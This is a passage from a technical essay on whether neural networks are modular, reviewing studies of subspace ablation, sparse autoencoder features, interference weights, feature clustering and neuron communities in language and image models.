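The output layer recovers a as (h_1 + h_2)/√2 and b as (h_1 − h_2)/√2. All eight weights have the same size, 0.707, so the wiring diagram doesn't show that there are two functions. If we group h_1 with the input and output for a, and h_2 with those for b, half of each group's connection strength goes to the other group. The n-cut is therefore 1 and Q is 0, and no other grouping has a Q above 0.

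We can rotate the hidden layer's axes by replacing h_1 with (h_1 + h_2)/√2, which is a, and h_2 with (h_1 − h_2)/√2, which is b. If we adjust the weights to match, the new network gives the same outputs as the old one on every input.

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Best Q with two groups | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lowest n-cut with two groups | 1 | 0 |
| Output for a after deleting the first hidden neuron | (a − b)/2 | 0 |
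| Output for b after deleting the first hidden neuron | (b − a)/2 | b |

A graph score can therefore range from its worst value to its best even though the network computes the same thing and its functions are just as separable.

Weight masks do better on this example. Four of the original weights lead from the input for a or to the output for a. Deleting those four silences a and leaves b exactly right, because b's contributions to the two neurons still combine correctly. But this works only because a and b enter and leave on neurons of their own. Suppose that they arrive already mixed, and that a layer has to double a, keep b the same, and pass them on in the same mixture. Its weights are

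1.5  0.5

0.5  1.5

and each of them serves both signals. No choice of weights to delete would silence one signal and leave the other working. The table of weights is nevertheless a sum of two simpler tables, one that acts only on a (with every entry equal to 1) and one that acts only on b (with entries of 0.5 and −0.5). The functions are separate here too, but they are not separate sets of weights.

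The two networks are exactly equivalent because the hidden layer has no activation function. With a ReLU or tanh, rotating the axes before applying the function would change the network's outputs. Researchers can still test a direction in such a layer without altering the weights by rotating the activations after the function has been applied, setting a coordinate to zero, reversing the rotation, and running the rest of the network.

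### Three features in two dimensions

Rotation solves the problem only when the functions lie at right angles. Consider three features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has an overlap of −0.5. When only feature 2 is active, reading the layer along the three directions gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Deleting feature 1's direction from the layer reduces the reading for feature 2 from 1 to 0.75 and changes its leak into feature 3 from −0.5 to −0.75.

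How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If feature 2 is active alone and the network reads the layer through a ReLU, the negative leak becomes zero. The only remaining effect is that feature 2 is a quarter weaker, which a later layer could correct by multiplying by 4/3. But if features 2 and 3 are both active, their readings fall from 0.5 each to zero, because deleting feature 1's direction leaves them pointing in opposite directions, so they cancel.

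A more careful way to remove feature 1 is to measure how much of the activation is due to feature 1 and how much to feature 2, then subtract only feature 1's part rather than everything along its direction. This corresponds to using axes that are not at right angles. It leaves feature 2 unharmed but damages feature 3 instead. The three directions add up to zero, so feature 3's direction is the negative of the other two added together. Subtracting the feature 1 part from it leaves the exact opposite of feature 2, and feature 3's reading falls from 1 to 0.5.

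A layer with D dimensions can have at most D independent directions. In superposition, by definition, the layer represents more than D features, so no change of axes can completely separate them all.

Testing features two at a time would miss the fact that all three cannot be separated together. If only features 1 and 2 occur in the test, the careful method separates them perfectly. The same is true of features 1 and 3, and of features 2 and 3.

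### Searching for separate subspaces

The most direct test of premise 2 so far comes from Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They argue that researchers have confused the claim that individual neurons are not specialised with the claim that the network's computation is not modular. To tell the two apart, they look for the change of axes that best separates two chosen functions, restricting the search at three levels.

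A matrix M changes the axes by turning a layer's activations h into z = Mh. The coordinates of z are divided into one block for function A, one for function B, and a residual for everything else. At the permutation level, M may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons. At the orthogonal level, M may rotate the axes, which preserves lengths and angles. At the invertible level, M may also stretch and skew the axes, with a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others. Each level includes the previous one. The two-signal network would pass at the orthogonal level but not at the permutation level, and two features 120 degrees apart would need the invertible level.

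For networks trained on explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues train M together with two simple linear readouts. One must produce the right answers to task A using only block A, and the other must do the same for task B using block B. The loss is

L = L_task(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_task(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λ L_reg

where f_A and f_B are the readouts, y_A and y_B are the right answers, and L_reg keeps M within its level. This rewards each block for containing enough information for its own task. It doesn't directly reward the network for failing when the block is missing.

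They therefore test each separation by intervening on the running network. At every time step they convert the activations to z, set one block to zero, convert back, and let the network continue. They summarise the results in a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B), 0)

Here s_A is the fall in accuracy on task A after removing block A, and c_A, the collateral damage, is the fall in accuracy on task A after removing block B. s_B and c_B are defined analogously for task B. The index is high only if removing each block greatly reduces accuracy on its own task and has little effect on the other.

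### What they found in networks trained on many tasks

Their main experiment concerns recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back to themselves at each time step. Neuroscientists use these networks to model how a brain might handle many tasks. According to Saha and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2019) found that neurons in such networks formed clusters specialised for particular tasks when the activation function was softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, but not when it was tanh. Yang and colleagues took this to mean that tanh networks lacked modular structure. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) suggested instead that the networks had functional structure that was not aligned with individual neurons.

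To test this, Saha and colleagues trained networks with 256 neurons on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that have little in common. In "Anti", the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In "DM1", it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. They called a neuron specialised if the variance of its activity during one task was more than three times its variance during the other. In the softplus network, 74% of neurons were specialised, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

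| How the blocks were chosen | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found by training | within 0.59–0.73 | 0.08 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing neurons would suggest that the two tasks are inseparable, but removing subspaces would show a clear double dissociation. This is a counterexample to premise 2 in a trained network rather than one built as a counterexample. The separation is still weaker than in the softplus network. A network that answered in random directions would be right about a fifth of the time, so the DDI on these tasks would not normally exceed around 0.8.

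The tanh network may not be a rotated copy of the softplus network. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports that, on other simple tasks, the activity of tanh networks follows different paths from that of ReLU and sigmoid networks. The activation function can therefore change the solution as well as its alignment with the neurons.

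Saha and colleagues found a starker difference between the levels in a second experiment, using a task introduced by Mante and colleagues (2013). The network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which one to report. In ten tanh networks, neither sets of neurons nor rotations separated motion from colour at any block size, but invertible maps did. Intact networks got 87.2% right on both. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy on motion to 50.8% and on colour to 83.6%, while removing the colour block reduced accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion to 84.6%. From these averages, the smaller intended fall is 0.314 and the larger collateral fall is 0.036, which gives a DDI of about 0.28. The maximum is about 0.37, because guessing gives 50% on this task.

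Two other findings from this experiment complicate the idea that each function has its own subspace. Removing the residual block reduced accuracy on both motion and colour to about 72%, so the network also relied on structure that the two functions shared. Saha and colleagues also used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence, and another for colour. Both directions predicted the evidence well, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can carry information that the network doesn't depend on, so the ablation test is better evidence of what the network uses than a successful readout is.

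### Could the method have created the separation?

A flexible enough map might be able to separate almost anything. Saha and colleagues chose the functions in advance and fitted M to separate them. During fitting, they periodically saved the version that did best on an approximate measure of selective damage, so they partly tuned the method to the result it was supposed to test. The invertible scores in the table are the best across the block sizes and limits on stretching that they tried.

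Their controls remove much of this worry. In the motion and colour networks, they compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched space by the same amounts in different directions. The average DDI was 0.26 for the learned maps and 0.0009 for the random ones. When they shuffled the right answers and refitted the maps, the average DDI was 0.01. Flexibility alone does not produce a double dissociation, so the learned maps must reflect something present in the networks.

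The result does not show whether training favoured that separation. In a space of 256 dimensions, two unrelated tasks might end up in separable subspaces simply because there is plenty of room. One could check by taking a recurrent network with random, untrained connections, training only its output weights on both tasks, and measuring the DDI. If that network scored as well as the trained ones, the result would still be a counterexample to premise 2 but would not be evidence for premise 1. The random-map and shuffled-answer controls do not address this, because both use the same trained networks. Saha and colleagues also did not test whether further training could change one function without disturbing the other, which is the advantage that the selection argument depends on.

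### When the tasks themselves share parts

Saha and colleagues also paired DM1 with each of two variants of it. The first adds a delay between the stimuli, so the network also needs memory. In the second, the network must ignore half of its input. Even with the best settings for an invertible map, the DDI was at most 0.052 in the softplus network and 0.002 in the tanh network.

They present these failures as evidence that their method does not find separation everywhere, which is fair. But a low score on related tasks is not evidence that a network lacks modules. A perfectly modular network might have one part that compares stimuli and another that remembers them. DM1 would use the first part, and the delayed version would use both. Removing the comparison part would ruin both tasks, so no removal would harm DM1 while sparing the delayed version. The DDI would be zero, even though the network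 had exactly the modules we hope to find.

Driscoll and colleagues' results suggest that this is a realistic possibility. As *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* summarises them, a network trained on many tasks reuses "dynamical motifs", which are recurring patterns in how its activity evolves, both between tasks and between stages of a task. If the motifs are the modules, we should look for these shared operations rather than a separate subspace for each task. We could then test whether it is possible to remove one operation, such as memory, while sparing another, such as comparison.

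Unlike these recurrent networks, the networks Csordás and colleagues trained learned addition twice instead of reusing it. The recurrent networks handle one task at a time through the same inputs and outputs, which makes reuse easier. The two additions used different inputs and outputs, and Csordás and colleagues suspected that ordinary networks have trouble learning to route information from different places through the same part. So the parts we find may depend as much on how information enters and leaves a network as on the structure of the problem.

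### Evidence from image and language models

Saha and colleagues had no simple tasks with right answers for models trained by others, so they trained M using pairs of examples. They combined photographs with artistic styles. They rewarded one block for placing images of the same scene close together, whatever their style, and the other for placing images in the same style close together, whatever the scene. For language models, they used pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different words, and pairs with the same grammatical structure but different content.

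They then tested the blocks by retrieval. For each new image, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio in the table is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style block, divided by that share in the content block. The content ratio is defined similarly. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For sentences, the table gives a block's accuracy at retrieving its own kind of match minus the other block's accuracy on the same task, divided by the first block's accuracy. Zero means no advantage, and 1 means the other block never finds the match.

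| Model and measure | Permutation | Orthogonal | Invertible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base (images), style ratio | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base (images), content ratio | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 (images), style ratio | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50 (images), content ratio | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-2 XL (language), grammar advantage | 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL (language), meaning advantage | 0 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

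Most of the image models followed the same pattern as Swin-Base, but the ResNet family did not separate content from style well at any level. Two controls on Swin-Base support the positive results. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels, the ratios stayed close to 1. When they tried to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit it showed, the method failed, as it should, because the exact content determines the digit.

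These results show that information about content and style, or about grammar and meaning, lies largely in different directions, but not that the models use it separately. The study's abstract describes the dissociations as occurring "under subspace ablation", but for these models Saha and colleagues measured retrieval and did not test how removing a subspace affected the model's behaviour. They acknowledge that the natural next step is a behavioural test, such as checking whether removing the content subspace impairs object recognition but spares judgements about texture. Such a test matters because, in the motion and colour networks, the directions that best predicted the evidence turned out to be unnecessary.

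A smaller reason for caution is that sentences with the same meaning often share words, as Saha and colleagues note, so the meaning block may partly track vocabulary. Another is that in some of their image tests, the fitted map stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. Such a map can separate two almost parallel subspaces by magnifying tiny differences between them, and later layers of the model may not respond to differences that small. Most of their maps were far less extreme, and the separation did not depend on the extreme ones.

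### How far subspaces can go

In the tanh networks, a test based on neurons finds no modules, but a test based on directions finds two. This is enough to reject premise 2 as a general claim about trained networks. Premise 2 remains more plausible where extra connections use up limited resources. Saha and colleagues point out that if a function has its own neurons, any part of the network that needs it can connect to those neurons alone. If the function is spread across a layer, that part must connect to many neurons. The extra connections use a brain's resources, whereas an ordinary artificial network has little or no penalty for them.

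These experiments barely touch on superposition. Saha and colleagues distinguish their question from superposition, and separated only two functions at a time in layers with far more than two dimensions. In the motion and colour networks, blocks of about 15 dimensions were enough for nearly the full effect. A layer of 256 dimensions has room for at most 17 independent blocks of that size, which is plenty for 11 tasks, especially if some tasks share parts.

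Whether a language model has enough room to give each function an independent subspace depends on how finely we divide its functions. A layer with several thousand dimensions could hold hundreds of independent subspaces for broad functions, such as handling grammar or recognising which language a text is in, but not one for each of a million features. If the modules are broad, each could contain many overlapping features, and the overlap would matter only between features in different modules. This arrangement would require the features themselves to fall into groups.

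## Whether features form modules

To find out whether features fall into groups, researchers first need a list of features, which they usually get from a sparse autoencoder. These lists have encouraged a new reply to the objection from shared neurons.

### From activations to a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, its dictionary. Given activations x, it calculates how active each feature is and then rebuilds x from the active ones:

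f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i·x + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here e_i is the direction along which the autoencoder detects feature i, d_i is the direction that it adds back, and c_i and b are constants. Training minimises the average, over many inputs, of

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) |d_i|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so using fewer features to describe an input lowers the loss, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the factor |d_i|, the length of the direction, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every activity and lengthening the directions to match, even though the description would be no sparser.

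Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature, for example, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use.

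An autoencoder describes the state of a layer but not what the network does with it. Language models do much of their computing in MLPs, blocks of ordinary neurons that read the activations and add their results back. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. Like an autoencoder, it uses a large dictionary of rarely active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes per-layer transcoders, which reproduce the output of one MLP, from cross-layer transcoders, which also predict contributions to the outputs of later MLPs.

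### The reply: a larger and sparser network

If a layer with a few thousand neurons carries millions of features, we can think of the network as an approximation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses this picture. Polysemantic neurons would then be a side effect of fitting the larger network into the smaller one, and we should look for modules among the units of the larger network. On this reply, premise 3 of the objection, that unrelated features share neurons, is true, but premise 2, that modules are groups of neurons or weights, is false.

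Features seem easier to group than neurons. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that groups the units a model used on one prompt by meaning. On 100 prompts about the capitals of US states, it found a group for 60.2% of the transcoder features but only 21.6% of the MLP neurons. Because the pipeline groups units by meaning and handles one prompt at a time, these results don't show whether the features of the whole network form clusters.

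### Few active features, many connections

The larger network has sparse use, but modules in the sense of clusters require sparse interaction, which doesn't follow from it. Suppose a network has seven features, and that exactly three are active on each of seven kinds of input:

123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356

Suppose also that whenever two features are active together, one affects the other. Each of the 21 possible pairs occurs in exactly one of the seven inputs, so across all inputs, every feature interacts with every other. However we divide the seven features into groups, Q (the modularity score from the retina experiments) never rises above zero. A network of six features with two kinds of input, 123 and 456, also has three active features at a time, but its features fall into two groups with no connections between them, and Q is 0.5. Someone who examined only one input at a time would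 see three features and three connections in either network.

Research on autoencoders reflects the same distinction. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, each limited to k active features, so at most k² connections between them can matter on any one input. Limiting the number of active features does not make as many of those connections as possible close to zero, so the method adds a separate training objective for this. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), by contrast, uses a training method that activates one block of neurons per layer for each input but does not directly try to form weakly interacting clusters.

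Dictionaries for some networks seem to need more interactions between features than dictionaries for others. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses crosscoders, dictionaries that cover several layers at once, and penalises features for sharing a neuron. In a small model trained on children's stories, a single feature could account for up to 92% of a neuron's total feature weight while the reconstruction loss rose by only 25%. In a model that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), the loss rose sharply once that share passed 60%. Each neuron in that model carries at least a sine and a cosine, and the calculation needs both.

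### Interference weights

Superposition adds connections that the task doesn't require. The pentagon network from earlier, which stores five features in two dimensions, only copies each feature from input to output. With five dimensions it would need five connections, one per feature, and a graph of these connections would have a Q of 0.8. In the compressed network, the weight from feature j to feature i is the dot product of their directions, W_i·W_j, so there are 25 connections, five of weight 1, ten of weight 0.309 and ten of weight −0.809. The best grouping of that graph has a Q of about 0.15, even though the network still performs five separate functions, and performs them well when the features occur one at a time.

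Olah and colleagues call the 20 extra connections interference weights. These weights change the output when the relevant features are active, but they either raise the loss or leave it unchanged. Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define them precisely. The first is to compare each weight with the one that the larger, uncompressed network would have. The second is to delete each feature-to-feature weight in turn and measure how much the loss changes.

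Their first toy model stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. Of its 10,000 feature-to-feature weights, only the 100 that connected a feature to itself were useful, and the other 9,900 were interference. They trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a similar pattern in one-layer language models, which suggests but doesn't prove that interference weights are common outside toy models.

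A second toy model shows why researchers may not be able to remove interference by ignoring every weight below some cut-off. The network had to imitate a circuit made of eight separate blocks, with 128 features compressed into 16 dimensions. Its useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues could not keep all the properties they wanted from this model once training had fully converged, so it may be a poor guide to well-trained networks. The uncompressed circuit is perfectly modular, so running a clustering algorithm on the learned weights would directly test whether interference can hide modules, but Olah and colleagues were studying a different question and report no such test.

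A third experiment is more worrying for clustering features by their weights. It used two sets of 100 features, and features from one set never occurred with features from the other. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them and included very large negative values. This makes sense because negative overlaps are harmless between features that never occur together. An algorithm that used only the size of the weights could therefore find very strong connections between two groups of features that never occur together.

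### Why one input is easier than the whole network

Interference weights cause less trouble if we ask only why a model gave a particular answer. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* produces such graphs by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the model's MLPs. In the version that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses, the contribution of feature s to feature t is

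A = a_s w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the weight from s to t. An inactive feature contributes nothing, however large its weights are. If 300 features are active in each of two layers, there are 90,000 connections to consider, and if one of them comes from interference, it still belongs in the graph because it really did affect the answer.

There are 100 trillion weights between two dictionaries of 10 million features each. To map the whole network, we would need to know which of these weights serve a purpose. Both definitions of an interference weight require far too much computation to apply at this scale, since one involves optimising the full table of weights and the other involves testing each weight separately. Olah and colleagues say they turned to attribution graphs largely to avoid this problem. They also tried substitutes that need less computation, such as a weight's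 average effect or how often it has any effect. These looked promising for keeping most of the useful effect, rather than most of the useful weights. But they describe all their results as preliminary and hold them with low confidence.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in real language models. One transcoder feature responds to insects that live on plants, yet some of its strongest connections by weight are to unrelated features. Checking the connections against activations filters out the unrelated ones. Without this check, there is no principled way to tell signal from noise in the weights, and the middle layers are especially noisy.

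### Grouping features by how they interact

Lucius Bushnaq, one of the three researchers behind *Selection Theorems*, later led a direct search for modules among features. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) describes a new set of axes for each layer, meant to interact as sparsely as possible. The researchers did not specify what the modules should do, unlike Saha and colleagues, who chose two functions in advance and fitted axes to separate them.

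The method first finds a layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. It drops those with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then calculates how strongly each direction affects the next layer, rotates the axes to line up with the strongest effects, and drops directions that have no effect. To measure the connection between two features, it raises the activations from zero to their actual values, adds up one feature's effect on the other along the way, and averages over many inputs. The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in graphs, then searches for the grouping with the highest Q. The baseline for comparison used principal components alone.

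The results were good on small networks. In classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories, the new axes always needed fewer connections than principal components did. In one network, keeping 25 connections between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, even though the two hidden layers, with 60 neurons each, had 3,600 possible connections between them. A single direction in each layer accounted for almost all of the network's ability to tell animals from vehicles. The method was also tested on five transformers (the standard design for language models) trained on modular addition. In the cleanest of these, with the algorithm's settings adjusted for that network, the clusters mostly matched the different frequencies the network uses, as they should. But Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the clustering was not reliable.

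Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80–95% of the connections in GPT2-small, an early language model, while raising the loss by less than 0.1. This is weaker evidence of sparsity than it sounds, because principal components did almost as well and 0.1 is a fairly large increase. In a layer with 768 directions, removing 90% of the connections still leaves each direction with about 77. The features were no easier to interpret than principal components, and the researchers found no evidence of modularity in the language models' interaction graphs.

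This is the strongest negative result so far, but it counts against some versions of the reply more than others. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect it failed because of this assumption. If language models represent features in superposition, each of the method's axes would mix many features, and a graph of mixed features would look dense even if the features themselves formed clear groups. Testing the reply would require the same analysis with a dictionary that has more features than the layer has dimensions, where interference weights become a problem.

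### Grouping features that occur together

Most researchers who group dictionary features do so by whether the features are active on the same text, which is easier to measure. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Geometry of Concepts* with about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They counted how often each pair of features occurred in the same 256-token block across 50,000 documents, converted the counts into correlations, and divided the features into clusters. With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

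They then tested whether features in the same cluster also have similar directions. They grouped the features again by direction, and the two groupings agreed more than they did with shuffled labels, by 954 standard deviations. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's cluster from its direction, and it did better than one given random directions, by 74 standard deviations.

Numbers this large rule out chance, but they do not measure how strong the relationship is, because with thousands of features even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. Li and colleagues also showed only that features which occur together tend to point in similar directions, not that the clusters interact little. Features for integrals and for theorems would occur in the same documents even if neither affected the other, because mathematicians use both. The algorithm also returns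 as many clusters as the researcher asks for.

The same limits apply to related work. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applies the Leiden algorithm to dictionary features from Geneformer, a model trained on the gene activity of single cells. It finds 141 groups of features that are active together. These groups, 6 to 12 per layer, contain 96.0–99.5% of the features in use. The study argues that random activity would produce an undifferentiated graph, but high coverage is weak evidence of modules because the algorithm assigns every connected feature to some group. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) makes 814 clusters in a similar way and uses them to analyse training data, which requires only that the clusters be useful.

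The groups also depend on how similarity between features is measured. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) grouped features of GPT-2 Small by the patterns of words around them. They found families for punctuation, languages and scripts, and code templates that they did not recover when they grouped the same features by direction.

### Removing groups of features

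A better test is to remove a group of features and see what the model can no longer do. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. For a prompt such as a question about China's capital, they connected two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each connected set of the remaining features as a component.

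Some components corresponded to a country and others to a kind of fact. Removing the China component changed the model's top answer from Beijing to Madrid, which is still a capital. Removing the China component and strengthening the Nigeria one made the model answer as if the question had been about Nigeria. Swaps like this worked 96% of the time for countries, 93% for kinds of fact, and 90% for both at once. With only the single most influential feature instead of the whole component, the rates fell to 83%, 83% and 75%, so the groups account for more of the function than any one member.

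Deng and colleagues also measured how much removing the components for one task damaged performance on the others. The table gives the model's accuracy on each task after each removal. When they tested the model on the task whose components they had removed, they left out the questions that those components were supposed to answer.

| Components removed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
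|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Country facts and word translation come close to a double dissociation, since removing either kind of component changes the answers on its own task and mostly spares the other. The verb components do not, because removing them damages performance on every task. Swapping them also worked much less often, with success rates averaging 48% for changing the verb and 23% for changing what to do with it.

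This is the best evidence so far that groups of dictionary features can have separate effects in a language model, but Deng and colleagues chose by hand which components should represent each country, word or relation, and they merged several components for two of the three tasks. Comparing the components with random groups of equally active features would also help. They also excluded common features from the analysis from the start. In preliminary tests, removing those features from the model made its output incoherent, so the components depend on features that all the tasks share.

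### Groups of neurons, after all

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) went back to neurons in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the five most influential MLP neurons in each layer for each prompt. They connected two neurons if both appeared on the same prompts far more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used the Leiden algorithm to find groups, which they call communities. They tested on new prompts whether removing a community changed the prediction and whether the model still worked without the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

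One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". The effect of removing neurons is measured by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions don't change. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Removing all of the 86,016 MLP neurons in these layers except those six, and four others that are influential on many kinds of prompt, gave a median of only 0.053. Other communities handle plurals, closing brackets, addition and copying names from earlier in the text.

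Premise 2 is therefore sometimes right, even for language models. Small groups of neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. The remaining prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or communities that the search missed. Shilov and colleagues' tests show what a community does on the prompts where it matters, but not whether removing it would leave everything else unaffected. Six random neurons are also a weak baseline, because the method had already selected for influential neurons.

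The distinction between neurons and features may also be less sharp than the reply suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are essentially single neurons, while others combine several. In one case, the first of three neurons responded to "red" and "transparent", the second to colour words in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". The transcoder had features that responded only to "red", with weights close to combinations of a few neurons' weights. Here a feature-based graph would show one clear concept where a neuron-based graph would show three neurons with mixed roles.

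### How the dictionary shapes the modules

Any graph of features depends on the dictionary that supplies its nodes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes classical results showing that if every activation is an exactly sparse combination of features, and the combinations are varied enough, only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its entries. But features in the same module will tend to occur together, so the combinations may be least varied within modules. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together. Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs among the known problems of sparse autoencoders.

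Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary, often a larger one, replaces one feature with several narrower ones. This can make a network look more modular. Suppose three features for code all connect to each other, three features for English prose do the same, and a feature for the word "if" connects to all six. The highest modularity Q for any grouping of these features is 0.22. A larger dictionary might instead have one feature for "if" in code and another for "if" in prose, each connected only to its own group. Q is then 0.5, although the network has not changed. Splitting can also create false modules, because ten narrow versions of one feature will share the same neighbours and look like a cluster. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can do well on standard tests while splitting features in this way.

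Feature absorption has a different cause, the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents "begins with s" and "snake" along directions at right angles, and both have strength 1 on the word "snake". If the dictionary has a feature of length 1 for each direction, both features are active on the word and the penalty is 2λ. If the "snake" feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can represent the word by itself with a penalty of 1.41λ and no loss of accuracy. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "begins with s" feature is inactive on "snake". In a feature graph, the connections from "snake" to anything related to spelling then start from an animal feature, which links two groups that may be separate in the network.

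Part of the network is also missing from the graph. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes how researchers handle this gap in attribution graphs by adding an error term, calculated separately for each input, that makes up the difference between the transcoder and the real MLP. This term keeps the account of one prompt accurate, but it has no fixed meaning, so it can't be a node in a map of the whole network. If two groups of features affect each other mainly through the unexplained part, the map will show them as separate.

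Finally, a feature may have more than one dimension. For example, some language models seem to arrange the days of the week around a circle. Li and colleagues cite evidence that several dictionary entries can together reconstruct one such multi-dimensional feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) treats groups of features that vary together continuously as parts of one geometric object. A cluster of seven dictionary features might then be a single feature split into seven parts rather than a module. Dictionary features can also be broken down into simpler ones, according to work that Li and colleagues mention.

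The autoencoder's design also affects the geometry of its features. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), standard autoencoders push all features towards right angles with each other, while one that selects features sequentially allows similar directions for features that aren't active together. Groups based on direction will therefore partly reflect the autoencoder's design. The clustering algorithm affects the groups too. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* shows that a standard algorithm tends to split the modules of layered networks, because it assumes that any two nodes can be connected, not just those in neighbouring layers.

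Researchers could reduce this dependence by training several dictionaries of different sizes and designs on the same model and keeping only the groups that recur. They could then remove each group from the model and check whether one function fails while the others still work. A group that passed both tests would be hard to dismiss as a product of the dictionary.

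## Separate circuits that share the same neurons

According to Premise 4, functions that share neurons are not separable. The two-neuron layer is a counterexample, but it carries only two signals, as many as it has neurons. A harder test is whether a network can run many more independent circuits than it could if each had its own neurons, and whether removing one would leave the others intact. Researchers have mostly studied this by designing such networks on paper and proving limits on how many circuits fit.

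### Storing features and computing with them

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues only stores features, since it compresses a list of numbers and recovers the same list. A network that computes has to produce new features from old ones, in a form that later layers can use. Suppose one feature is active when a text contains the first name "Michael", and another when it contains the surname "Jordan". To recall facts about the basketball player, the network needs a feature that is active only when both of these are. This is the logical operation AND, and if x_1 and x_2 are each 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute it:

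x_1 AND x_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1)

A network that used a separate neuron to check each pair of 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that far fewer are enough if only a few features are active at a time. In its construction, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron outputs zero if fewer than two of its features are active, and otherwise one less than the number that are active. To compute whether features 1 and 2 are both active, the network averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

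For example, if each feature connects to a random tenth of 10,000 neurons, any two features share about 100 neurons. The table shows the average output of the neurons that features 1 and 2 share.

| Active features | Average output | Right answer for "1 AND 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.03 | 0 |

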